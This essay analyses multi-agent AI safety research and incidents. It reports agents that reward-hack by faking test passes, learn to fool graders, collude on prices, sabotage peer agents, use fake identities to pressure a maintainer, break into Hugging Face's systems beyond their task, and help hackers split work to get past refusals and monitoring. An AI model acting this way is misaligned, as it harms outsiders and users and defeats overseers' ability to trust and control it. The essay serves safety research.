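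There is some evidence that companies invest in coordination. Anthropic compared a coordinating swarm of agents with a set of independent agents in a search for software vulnerabilities. In the core parts of the code, the models processed about the same amount of text per vulnerability with either method. The two methods had only 12 vulnerabilities in common, so using both would uncover more. Anthropic expects coordination and specialization to work better eventually. A developer with results like these doesn't need a safety grant to continue working on coordination.

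The funders of the joint call partly agree. They ask whether each proposal addresses "a clear market, coordination, or incentive failure" that commercial interests are unlikely to solve. This sensible filter should exclude much of the work on miscoordination within one company and favour research on collusion or market-wide crashes, where much of the harm falls on outsiders. The commercial argument would be more convincing if companies adopted protections that mainly benefit outsiders before any law or large customer required them. The gaps in the 2025 AI Agent Index suggest that few had done so by the end of that year.

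### Where scarce researchers should go

Shah and colleagues think powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, so they favour measures that developers can quickly add to current training methods. They also prioritise risks with foreseeable causes over more speculative ones. On that basis, a researcher who could work on either misalignment or multi-agent risk should probably choose misalignment, because the danger is better defined and developers can act on the results.

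Some alignment researchers add that their work makes competition between companies less dangerous. Companies are tempted to use a poorly aligned system when the safer one is less capable or more expensive, so narrowing that gap in capability or cost reduces the temptation. The main objection is that companies may deploy a system once it is reliable enough for their own purposes, well before it is safe for everyone else. Better alignment might then lead companies to deploy sooner without making the wider economy safer.

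Expert opinion doesn't settle whether to make each model safe first. One comment in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes multi-agent systems as "more a catalyst of other risks" than a risk in themselves. Another ranks multi-agent dynamics above other safety gaps, because agents could coordinate and exploit weaknesses faster than people can intervene. The first view doesn't necessarily make multi-agent safety a low priority, since removing a catalyst can reduce several risks at once.

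The best reply from the multi-agent programs is that few people work on the subject. Even if misalignment is the larger danger, an extra researcher may achieve more in a field that barely exists than in one with established teams at every leading lab. This argument is fairly strong for the next few dozen researchers, but it weakens as the field grows, and it depends on the field having problems that people can solve.

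Using the April plan's definition of structural risk, investigators could ask whether changing one system's alignment or safety controls would have prevented each serious incident. Such a change probably would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, if Anderson is right that the agents were already looking for ways to cheat. The answer is less clear for the German petrol stations, where higher margins may have depended on how rival algorithms responded to one another. If a large majority of incidents were like the Hugging Face attack, that would support putting single models first. But such incidents would be overrepresented, because a company is likely to notice a hacked server, while customers may never learn that two sellers' agents kept prices high.

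## Whether a group of safe agents stays safe

Developers could test agents one at a time if safe agents always formed a safe group, but safety may carry over to the group for some kinds of behaviour and not others. Agrawal and two colleagues have worked out when it carries over for an agent's willingness to be switched off.

### Accepting shutdown alone but not together

An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) explains why an agent that is unsure what people want might allow this. The agent can act without permission, switch itself off, or wait for a person to approve or stop the action. If it expects the person to judge correctly, it does best to wait, because the person will stop the action only if it would do harm.

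*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) studies two agents and one person who sometimes makes mistakes. In its example, a firm is considering two advertising campaigns, each controlled by an agent that can override the marketing manager. The campaigns would earn *u₁* and *u₂* if each ran alone. If both run, they split the budget and earn *0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂*. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other to lose 0.48, with a standard deviation of 1. The manager knows the true values but chooses somewhat randomly, favouring better options.

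The table gives the payoff each agent expects, with the first agent's listed first.

| | Second agent launches | Second agent waits | Second agent shuts down |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First agent launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **First agent waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **First agent shuts down** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If the second agent shuts down, the first prefers waiting (0.49) to launching (0.48). The same is true with the roles swapped, so each agent is corrigible by itself. But if the second agent waits, the first does better by launching (0.41 instead of 0.39), and then the second does better by launching too (0.10 instead of 0.03). The only equilibrium in which neither agent randomizes is for both to launch without permission, although each expects a worse result than if both had waited. An agent that waits risks the manager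 running only the other agent's campaign, which the waiting agent expects to lose money.

Agrawal and colleagues derive a condition for when an agent will wait. Let *μ* be the difference the agent expects its action to make, *σ²* the variance of that difference, and *β* how erratic the person is. If the agent's beliefs follow a normal distribution, it waits when

*|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β*

In the example *β* is 1, so an agent considering its own campaign alone has a limit of 0.5. It expects 0.48, just below the limit, so it does not launch. If the second campaign is already running, launching the first changes the firm's earnings by *0.4(u₁ − u₂)*. The variance of this change is only 0.32, which lowers the limit to 0.16, and the first agent launches because it expects a change of 0.384.

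Corrigibility always composes in one case, when the value of two actions together is exactly the sum of their separate values. Agents that would each wait alone will then also wait together, however many there are. A small departure from this sum can break the guarantee. An agent that expects 0.4 from its own action would wait, but if doing both actions added a bonus of 0.15, the total of 0.55 would exceed the limit and it would act.

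Agrawal and colleagues call the additive case "knife-edge" and describe group failures as the norm. That seems too strong, because the agents in their example were very close to acting alone. If each had expected its own campaign to earn 0.2 and the other's campaign to lose 0.2, it would have waited even if the other had launched. The limit also rises as the person becomes more reliable, so better overseers would make the problem rarer. An earlier paper, *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025), found particular cases in which uncertainty does lead several agents to accept shutdown.

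The agents in the model choose once, at the same time, and can't communicate. Researchers could test how often real agents would pre-empt their overseers by giving language models the advertising problem and letting them talk to each other before choosing.

### Copies of Claude at cross purposes

In 2026, Anthropic ran several experiments on groups of language models. In one, researchers told three copies of a Claude model to rewrite the same Python program, each in a different programming language. The program ran on a machine that all three could reach, and each copy started with no information about the others. Copies of every model tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. The agents disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly killed competing processes, and disguised their own code as another agent's.

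Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model and classified them by how they ended. An episode ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all of them agreed to stop. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, whereas 98% of episodes with Mythos 5, a more capable model, ended in a truce. Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours.

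That is a large improvement, but the Mythos models often locked the others out before agreeing to a truce, and on a company's live system the lockout could do damage in the meantime. The terms of a truce can also be a problem. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language ran fastest. The agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and the losers then abandoned their users' instructions. In many other episodes, the agents explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in, as their users would presumably have wanted.

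The conflict began with incompatible instructions, and the agents had enough access to the machine to attack one another. Ordinary limits on permissions would probably have prevented most of the damage. They probably would not have prevented the collusion in Anthropic's pricing experiment, in which three to eight agents sold goods with the same wholesale cost and each tried to maximize its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they used the public listings to match one another's prices to the penny.

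Another group overloaded a shared system without colluding. The agents had to get jobs through a queue with limited capacity, and they had no other way to coordinate. They wrote background programs that checked the queue 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,000. One agent checking too often might go unnoticed, but a large group doing so makes the system almost useless. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents could agree on rules, though whether the agents would follow those rules depends on their instructions and on the model.

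Copies of one model make such pile-ups more likely because they tend to make the same choice. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, 18 gave their code branch the same name. In another experiment, agents had to create "something impressive", and over half built either an image renderer or a compiler, even though they could talk to one another. Testing one copy can reveal a bad tendency, but not what happens when thousands of copies act on it at once.

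Newer models weren't always better at working together. Anthropic had swarms of up to 80 agents build a fantasy game. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents proposed hundreds of conflicting changes, most of which never became part of the game. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided these conflicts mainly by working in separate files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and got most of their changes accepted.

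Anthropic also tested how well agents judge what others tell them. A "listener" agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and the reports overlapped enough that its lies eventually contradicted the others. Nobody warned the listener that a source might be unreliable. Mythos 5 stayed about 85% accurate when the scout lied more often, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

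In a related experiment, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts known to all four agents favoured the wrong option, but each agent also held private facts that should have changed the group's choice. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly in about 85% of 400 episodes. Groups of the other models did so in 17–36%, which is worse than chance, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

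This is the clearest failure of composition in Anthropic's experiments, because the agents shared a goal and each could have solved the problem alone. It is a failure of competence, but it matters for safety because a panel of AI reviewers could approve a dangerous plan even though one of them had spotted the danger. Making agents more sceptical wouldn't fix both problems, since an agent that trusts its sources less may also dismiss another agent that has decisive evidence.

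### How an accepted cheat spreads

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. Vaid instructed them not to tamper with the tests or write code aimed at particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. The 17 preregistered experiments included 20,111 agents based on six models, though 16,129 of the agents used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

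When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of past submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference not to teamwork but to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 single agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and instructions without the sentence.

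Once agents had an example to copy, their teammates affected whether they cheated. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A later experiment varied the number of accepted cheats that agents could see.

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
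| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 trials where it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test. Developers can evidently build models that don't copy a teammate's cheat, at least for this kind of task.

Vaid concludes that rejecting a cheat offers little protection once other agents have seen it. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw one afterwards (34%) still cheated. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a higher share of gpt-5.6-luna agents in the table, 44%, cheated without seeing an accepted cheat. A better test added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater. That reduced copying from 96% to 68%, but most agents still cheated.

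Warnings from honest teammates worked well if they came early enough. After reading a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the record showed a cheat without any label, compared with 82% when the cheat had already been labelled as accepted.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated every round. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds, but only to 12% where planted honest agents posted warnings. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on the networks' second problem.

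Within a single conversation, cheating carried over from one problem to the next. After seeing an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% of agents cheated on the next, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. Restarting agents between tasks therefore looks like a simple precaution.

In most of the experiments, Vaid planted the first cheat, so the agent read a prepared file instead of interacting with a live teammate. All 84 agents copied the cheat when it came from a teammate, and 72 of 84 still copied it when the file presented it as their own earlier attempt. A developer could therefore find most of this weakness by testing one agent with a suitable file. Vaid recommends that evaluations let agents see graded work by others, which would be much easier than simulating a whole team.

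### Organizations that drop their members' scruples

Agents in a team can also have different roles. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave copies of a model different roles and compared this "organization" with one copy working alone. Ten of the 12 tasks were business proposals based on American enforcement cases. For example, one client was a regional bank that wanted higher profits, a goal that Countrywide Financial had pursued through discriminatory lending. The other two were to write software that recommended news, where false stories attracted more views, and software that decided which patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget.

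Organizations of Claude Opus 4.1 agents did better than a single agent on business goals but worse on ethics. The researchers measured the ethics of proposals by adherence to the constitution that Anthropic publishes for Claude, and the ethics of software by the share of misinformation or missed sepsis cases. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score, but this explained only about 22% of the ethics gap in the proposals. Human raters who didn't know which system had written a proposal also gave single agents higher ethics scores, 0.72 versus 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1.

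Transcripts suggest two causes. Managers divided the work into narrow parts, and an agent asked only to search the web or forecast revenue didn't consider whether the whole plan was acceptable. Other agents did raise concerns, but their colleagues ignored them and then stopped emailing them. In one of the news projects, an agent that had written a fairly balanced ranking system didn't mention the conflict when it approved a colleague's plan to maximize misinformation.

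Rearranging the organization made little difference across 90 configurations, but changing the model made a large one. With Opus 4.5, the ethics gap between single agents and organizations shrank from 0.483 to 0.045 for the proposals and from 0.154 to 0.007 for the sepsis task. The gap stayed at 0.142 for the news task, but Opus 4.5 raised the ethics scores of both single agents and organizations by 0.213. An organization of Opus 4.5 agents therefore scored higher on that task than a single Opus 4.1 agent, and a user may care more about that improvement than about the remaining gap.

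Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap for the two OpenAI models they tested. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in a group, and GPT-5 mini had trouble sending emails in the right format. The results support testing organizations separately but don't show that organizations are generally less ethical than their members.

### Where groups held up

Anderson argues that safe agents often don't make a safe group, but also discusses two results that count against this view. One is from Anthropic's search for software flaws, in which coordinating and independent agents were about equally efficient within the same parts of the code. Overall, a coordinating group of 45 Mythos Preview agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes), or about ten per million, while independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or about three per million.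 But roughly half of the group's finds were in parts of the code that the independent agents hadn't been told to search.

Coordination therefore gave the group no clear advantage that testing the agents separately would have missed. Anderson replies that coordination would help more in a real attack, because a group can take many actions before defenders respond, and one agent can tell another what kind of flaw to look for. Both points are plausible, but the experiment didn't test them.

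The other result concerns "mind viruses", ideas or goals that lead an agent to pass them on to others. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (*Mind Viruses*, 2026) used an automated search to find contagious ones, ranging from a love of whales to the belief that AI should dominate humans. They introduced some into teams of six coding agents and others into chains of agents that met in pairs, talked briefly and then lost their memory of the conversation. In the chains, an idea could persist only in an agent's files.

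In one set of chain experiments, an agent whose standing instructions contained the virus infected the next agent 55% of the time. A virus tends to spread exponentially when each infected agent meets more than *1/p* others, where *p* is the chance of infection at each meeting, so at 55% two meetings per infected agent would be enough.

But the viruses were easy to stop. Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions made it almost completely immune, even when the researchers searched for viruses that could overcome the warning. Warned agents sometimes persuaded infected ones to remove the virus from their files. Harmful ideas generally spread less well than benign ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every virus in the chain experiments, but capability alone didn't protect a model. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

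The same search failed to produce a successful virus in a simulated social network, where agents were more suspicious and other posts diluted the message. A version that also used an ordinary malicious program to overwrite agents' files had moderate success. Papadopoulos and colleagues also looked for viruses on Moltbook and found several attempts, but none spread very successfully. They call the risk "real but currently limited". Anderson suggests that their results may partly reflect how hard it is to simulate the ideas that would spread among working agents.

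A short warning worked surprisingly well here, given that Vaid's agents ignored an explicit rule against cheating. One possible reason is that following a mind virus means adopting a new goal, whereas cheating helps an agent finish the task it already has. Unlike Vaid's rule, the warning also included an instruction to expect attempts at influence. Adding a similar warning to Vaid's experiments would show whether that instruction matters.

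### From identical copies to mixed agents

Most of these experiments used copies of one model, while deployed agents will come from different developers and have different instructions, tools and histories, so Anthropic expects them to behave less alike. Failures that depend on all the agents making the same choice at once, such as the flooded queue, should become less common. Failures caused by dividing up work or trusting an approval label don't depend on the agents being identical, so they are more likely to also occur in mixed groups, though probably at different rates.

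Research on forecasting gives a rough idea of how much variety helps. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that errors had a correlation of 0.68 between runs of the same model and 0.40 between models from four different families. If *N* agents have an average error correlation of *ρ*, they are worth about this many independent forecasters:

*N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)*

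Ten copies of one model are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten agents from different model families to about 2.2. Mixing models therefore helps, but the group still falls far short of ten independent forecasters. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations, from 0.74 to 0.82, between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make similar mistakes, so mixing models may help less as they improve.

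*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that such figures depend on what researchers assume independent models would do. Models might fail together because a question is hard, not because they were trained alike. The reason matters less to someone choosing two AI monitors, since a second monitor that misses the same attacks as the first adds little protection.

Cheating can also pass between different models. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small open models until they cheated by interfering with the software that ran the tests, then showed the cheaters' code from other tasks to 14 target models. One cheater added a file that made failed tests look like passes. After seeing ten examples from that cheater, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of its submissions, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 77%, Claude Opus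 5 in 17% and GPT-5.5 in under 1%.

A cheap agent can therefore lead a much stronger one to cheat. The models also rank in roughly the reverse order from Vaid's study, where Claude resisted and OpenAI's models copied. The two studies used different model versions and different cheats, so neither supports a general claim that one company's agents are safer teammates. When the cheat ended the tests early, Opus 4.7 copied it only 19% of the time, perhaps because the cheat looked less like normal testing code. Hu and colleagues found that code review let fewer cheats through, although separate reviewers sometimes rejected honest work too.

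Evidence is mixed on whether differences between AI agents make them less likely to collude on prices. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that differences in, for instance, patience or model size weakened collusion. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) mixed models from DeepSeek, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and found that variety alone did not reduce collusion. The models most inclined to raise prices gained least from doing so, because others followed and took more of the profit. The two results could both hold if only some differences disrupt collusion. In that case, a regulator couldn't assume that a market with several AI suppliers would stay competitive.

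Telling agents not to collude is also unreliable. A simple instruction brought prices close to cost in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, but the written ban that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested had no reliable effect. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) found that warning agents based on DeepSeek-V3.1 lowered prices but left them above the competitive level, and that adding a new competitor worked best.

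The longest-running example of a mixed group is probably the AI Village, which now has 27 agents from several developers. Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, describes a game there in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally announced that it was a saboteur and then denied saying so. Another agent produced the timestamped logs, but the group began to doubt them, and the agent that had first noticed the confession apologized. In a campaign against poverty, the agents treated a charity's polite rejection as an endorsement and eventually told people that the charity used their tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people.

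These observations had no control group, so it isn't clear whether identical agents would have done worse. They do resemble the hidden-facts experiment, in which correct information failed to overcome a consensus. Mixing models from different developers evidently didn't prevent the same failure here.

Anderson recommends monitoring an agent with a model from a different family. The forecasting results modestly support this, and it would cost most companies little. Vaid suggests that a system should accept code only after it passes hidden tests. Where such tests exist, this would probably add more protection, because a well-made test doesn't share the models' blind spots. But much of what agents do, such as negotiating a contract or advising a client, has no equivalent test.

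## Whether agents that cooperate better are safer

An agent negotiates better if others can believe its promises, but believable promises help it make bad agreements, such as fixing prices, as much as good ones. Suppose two agents run drinks machines on the same street. Each can costs them $1, and 100 customers a day each buy one can from whichever machine is cheaper. If both agents charge $3, they split the customers and each earns $100 a day. An agent that cuts its price to $2.90 earns $190 a day until its rival responds, so neither has much reason to trust the other's promise to stay at $3.

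If each agent leaves $100 with a third party and forfeits it for undercutting the other, a promise not to undercut becomes believable, and customers pay three times what the drinks cost. The same kind of deposit could also back a promise to refund faulty cans, which would help customers, or a threat to start a ruinous price war, if the agent would forfeit the money by not following through.

The Cooperative AI Foundation began with the more hopeful view of such abilities and set out to improve AI's cooperative intelligence. According to its job advertisement *Chief Executive Officer* (2026), its mission is now to ensure that people can "understand and control the extent to which those AI systems cooperate", which could mean less cooperation as well as more. Applications closed in April 2026, so the incidents of that summer can't explain the change. The change is also incomplete, because the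 advertisement still describes cooperative AI as a field that strives to improve cooperative intelligence, though it says the foundation's basic understanding of the term may need to evolve.

### What the incidents show about cooperation

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected the intrusion through its own monitoring and reported it in *Security incident disclosure* (2026). On July 21, OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible. The agents were being tested on whether they could exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off, and were supposed to work in isolation. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, 93% were among those 198.

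OpenAI let three outside researchers examine about 1,300 transcripts. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents used an unofficial message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Most joined mainly to learn how to fool a grader that they believed would read their transcripts and disqualify anyone who had cheated, rather than to find answers. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 wanted information about the grader or access to it. OpenAI wasn't using a grader that read transcripts.

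Many of these agents cooperated well, judged only by how they treated one another. They passed on their notes before their runs ended, and they agreed on ways to pause or veto one another's actions. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages. Several ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing but give the others useful information. One agent promised to run such an experiment, tried to put it off, and apparently went ahead after another urged it to keep its promise. Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of free riding. The agents communicated, made commitments and supported institutions, all of which were goals for AI systems in the 2020 agenda for cooperative AI.

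The agents showed much less concern for anyone outside the group. They often recognized that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. Between three and six considered alerting a human, but none did. One agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but thought this might be improper. It asked for consent on the message board, where the agents gave or refused permission without involving any people, and dropped the plan after another agent vetoed it.

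Cooperation also made the agents more capable. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even given a very long time. The agents' willingness to cheat came first, as Anderson has argued, but their skill at cooperation made the cheating more dangerous.

OpenAI believes this behaviour grew out of training agents to work together through an official collaboration tool. Some agents then learned to improvise channels when the tool was switched off, and training rewarded them for it. In one training run that contributed to the main model in the attack, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed fairly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. This fits OpenAI's explanation but doesn't prove it, because the same training also rewarded agents for probing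 their surroundings. Comparing models trained with and without the collaboration tool would provide better evidence.

The outside investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse. Wijk and colleagues also delegated much of their analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI said in its report that it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. In late June its staff had linked suspicious activity to agents using a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.

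The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed a smaller case on August 4. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used invented identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused.

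Anderson describes Anthropic's agents as coordinating while they pressured the maintainer, but AISI lists the collaboration and the pressure separately. The collaboration consisted of one agent leaving public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents reusing accounts it had left behind. The pressure came from one agent posing as several people, so it is evidence of deception more than of cooperation. In its August report, AISI was still examining whether the agents knew they were affecting the real world, and auditing its earlier tests for similar behaviour. It had not yet agreed the scope of an independent review with METR, the evaluation group where two of the Hugging Face investigators work.

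In the third case, the espionage campaign split into harmless-looking tasks, people intended the harm from the start. Anthropic disclosed the campaign in November 2025 and calls the hacking group behind it GTG-1002. According to Anderson, the group had Claude divide up the work, which defeated both the model's refusals and Anthropic's monitoring. The agents served their principal, unlike OpenAI's agents, which defied theirs. Agents that were worse at teamwork would have been less useful to the hackers, but so would agents that asked what their tasks were for.

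The law firm Lowenstein warns that treating the summer's evaluation incidents as alike will lead to the wrong fixes. Only the Hugging Face attack gives strong evidence that agents' skill at cooperating made an incident worse. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, models' tendency to compromise outside systems fell more than a hundredfold when researchers gave them the instructions and software that customers get, which suggests that ordinary use is much safer.

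### How training might shape the failure

Epoch AI, a research organization, argued in *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) that developers would stop relying on prompts to make agents collaborate and would train them to do so instead. The only such training publicly known so far is of subagents, which take assignments from a lead agent. Anderson expects more complex forms of this training, and argues that each way of rewarding a group of agents encourages a different failure.

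| Training | What earns a reward | Failure Anderson expects | Basis for the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully cooperative | The group's success | Agents give up their own task for the group's, and may write messages that people can't follow | OpenAI's explanation of the Hugging Face attack |
| Relative performance | An agent's apparent share of the work | Free riding, false claims of credit and hidden work | Reasoning about incentives |
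| Competitive | Doing better than rivals | Threats, exploitation and attempts to gain power | Claude's conduct in a business simulation |

Fully cooperative training may not be the safest of the three, because an agent that readily defers to others will also defer to a group that is behaving badly. Limiting the length of messages adds another problem, because it gives agents a reason to develop a shorthand.

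Rewarding each agent for its own contribution should make it less deferential, but the developer then has to be careful about how to measure contributions. Suppose several agents work on a research project in which each can see the others' changes, and training rewards whichever agent made the best change. Each agent then has a reason to make its work hard for the others to copy. Researchers could test this fairly easily by training the same model under a shared reward and under an individual one, then comparing how clearly the agents document their work.

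Anderson doubts that an additional AI grader could simply penalize the bad behaviour. If misconduct still earns a high reward when the grader misses it, training may produce agents that are better at hiding it. This is a serious objection to relying on a grader alone, though how often agents learn to hide misconduct will depend on how much the grader misses.

### Claude in the vending machine business

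The evidence on competitive training comes mainly from Vending-Bench, a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs in which an AI runs a vending machine business and tries to end with as much money as possible. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel in the Arena version, where rival agents run machines at the same location. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes similar conduct by Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. The three models fixed prices, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

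According to Anderson, Anthropic attributed this to training in business skills and in resisting hostile agents. The company left both out when it trained Opus 4.8, and Anderson says the behaviours then disappeared. Andon Labs, however, found that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often than earlier models and without deception or attempts to gain power. In one run it agreed to a cartel and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. It also often threatened rivals with a price war if they broke an agreement. In one message, it pointed out that it and an ally had far larger reserves than the rival, which made the threat credible.

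Opus 4.8 was also easier to exploit. It sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and accepted supplier prices that Opus 4.7 would have bargained down by about half. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) found Opus 4.8 somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several settings, including against hidden malicious instructions, although the company's safeguards closed the gap in practice. The commentator thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, thought the missing training was the likely reason.

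That is plausible, but it probably doesn't fully explain the poor business results. Opus 4.8 did much better when Andon Labs lowered its reasoning effort. The company suspects that long reasoning filled the model's working memory, forcing it to condense its records more often and making it forget more. A model that loses track of its suppliers may fall for scams regardless of its attitude to other agents.

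The improvement in conduct also didn't last. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) called the next model a step back towards the earlier ones. In August, Opus 5 set a record average balance of $11,182 while fabricating bids from suppliers, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). Anthropic's explanation would look stronger if it had restored the omitted training for these models; otherwise, something else must also produce the behaviour.

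A high score for cooperation can be misleading. In the August contest, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to its rivals but soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Customers paid less because the agent didn't follow through, so they would have been worse off if it had been a more trustworthy partner to its rivals.

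These results come from a simulation, and Andon Labs notes that Opus 4.8 often recognized this, which may have made the misconduct seem harmless. When Opus 4.8 refused to collude, it usually seemed to be avoiding punishment, whereas the older Sonnet 4.5 gave ethical reasons. An agent that behaves well only to avoid a penalty needs someone to enforce the rules, so the market rules that Google DeepMind's researchers propose would matter more for Opus 4.8 than for Sonnet 4.5.

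### Whether rogue groups become more ambitious

Many agents can go wrong together without sharing a long-term plan. During the main period of the attack on Hugging Face, over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board joined in, most of them soon after finding the board. Anderson concludes that developers can't rely on evidence that their models have no hidden goal that persists across tasks. A situation that tempts one copy of a model may tempt the rest at about the same time. The July incident supports this well, at least for agents with the same kind of impossible task.

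Anderson also conjectures that rogue groups will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents they form from, for three reasons:

- Agents with ambitious goals need more help, so they are more likely to recruit others.
- Within a group, an agent that acquires a more ambitious goal will try harder to spread it.
- Shutdowns and monitoring remove the less persistent groups, and persistence tends to go with ambition.

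Anderson calls the evidence from Hugging Face mixed and the second reason more speculative. The agents did mostly try to recruit help after getting stuck, but they were stuck on a modest goal, passing a test, because many of the tasks were impossible. He expects that as agents become more capable, the ones that get stuck will increasingly be those with ambitious goals. That may be true on average, but developers will presumably keep setting impossible tasks by accident, and very capable agents with modest goals will get stuck on those too.

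The agents' methods escalated from asking for help to attacking a company, but their goal stayed much the same. The most active coordinator on the message board seems to have lost interest in Hugging Face once its helpers found no link to the test. This isn't the change in a group's goals that Anderson predicts, but it is only partly reassuring, because escalating methods can do great harm.

The argument about persistence has the weakest support. Anderson notes that the agents re-established their message board after OpenAI had cleared the original without detecting it. But OpenAI says some of its staff had seen the board, although the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not understand its significance. More importantly, no group survived the clearance. Agents in new test runs started a board on July 8, and about five hours later another agent that didn't know about it started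 the one that became the main channel. OpenAI says these agents came from a model trained while an earlier board was in use. A habit learned in training explains this better than the survival of an unusually persistent group. It also suggests that deleting a channel achieves little unless developers change the training.

### Ways to keep the benefits

One possible rule is that agents may cooperate only when their principals have agreed to it. OpenAI already intends something similar within its own systems, where it trains models to communicate through a tool it provides. Both summer incidents would have violated such a rule. But GTG-1002 wanted its agents to work together, and a shop owner may want an agent that fixes prices. Requiring consent protects principals but not outsiders, so agents would also need to refuse some kinds of cooperation even when their principals want them.

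A strict version would also block some helpful contact, such as the truces that copies of Claude made in Anthropic's experiment without any user's approval. An exception could let agents communicate in order to stop and call for a person. It shouldn't cover the contests in which losing agents abandoned their users' instructions, because that decision belonged to the users.

Another approach is to make agents resist pressure from their peers. OpenAI plans to expand its training so that agents can withstand manipulation through unverified channels. Anderson warns that an agent trained to resist outside influence may hold more firmly to its current goal and become harder to correct. Claude's record in Vending-Bench gives this worry some support, since Anthropic attributed part of its misconduct to training against hostile agents.

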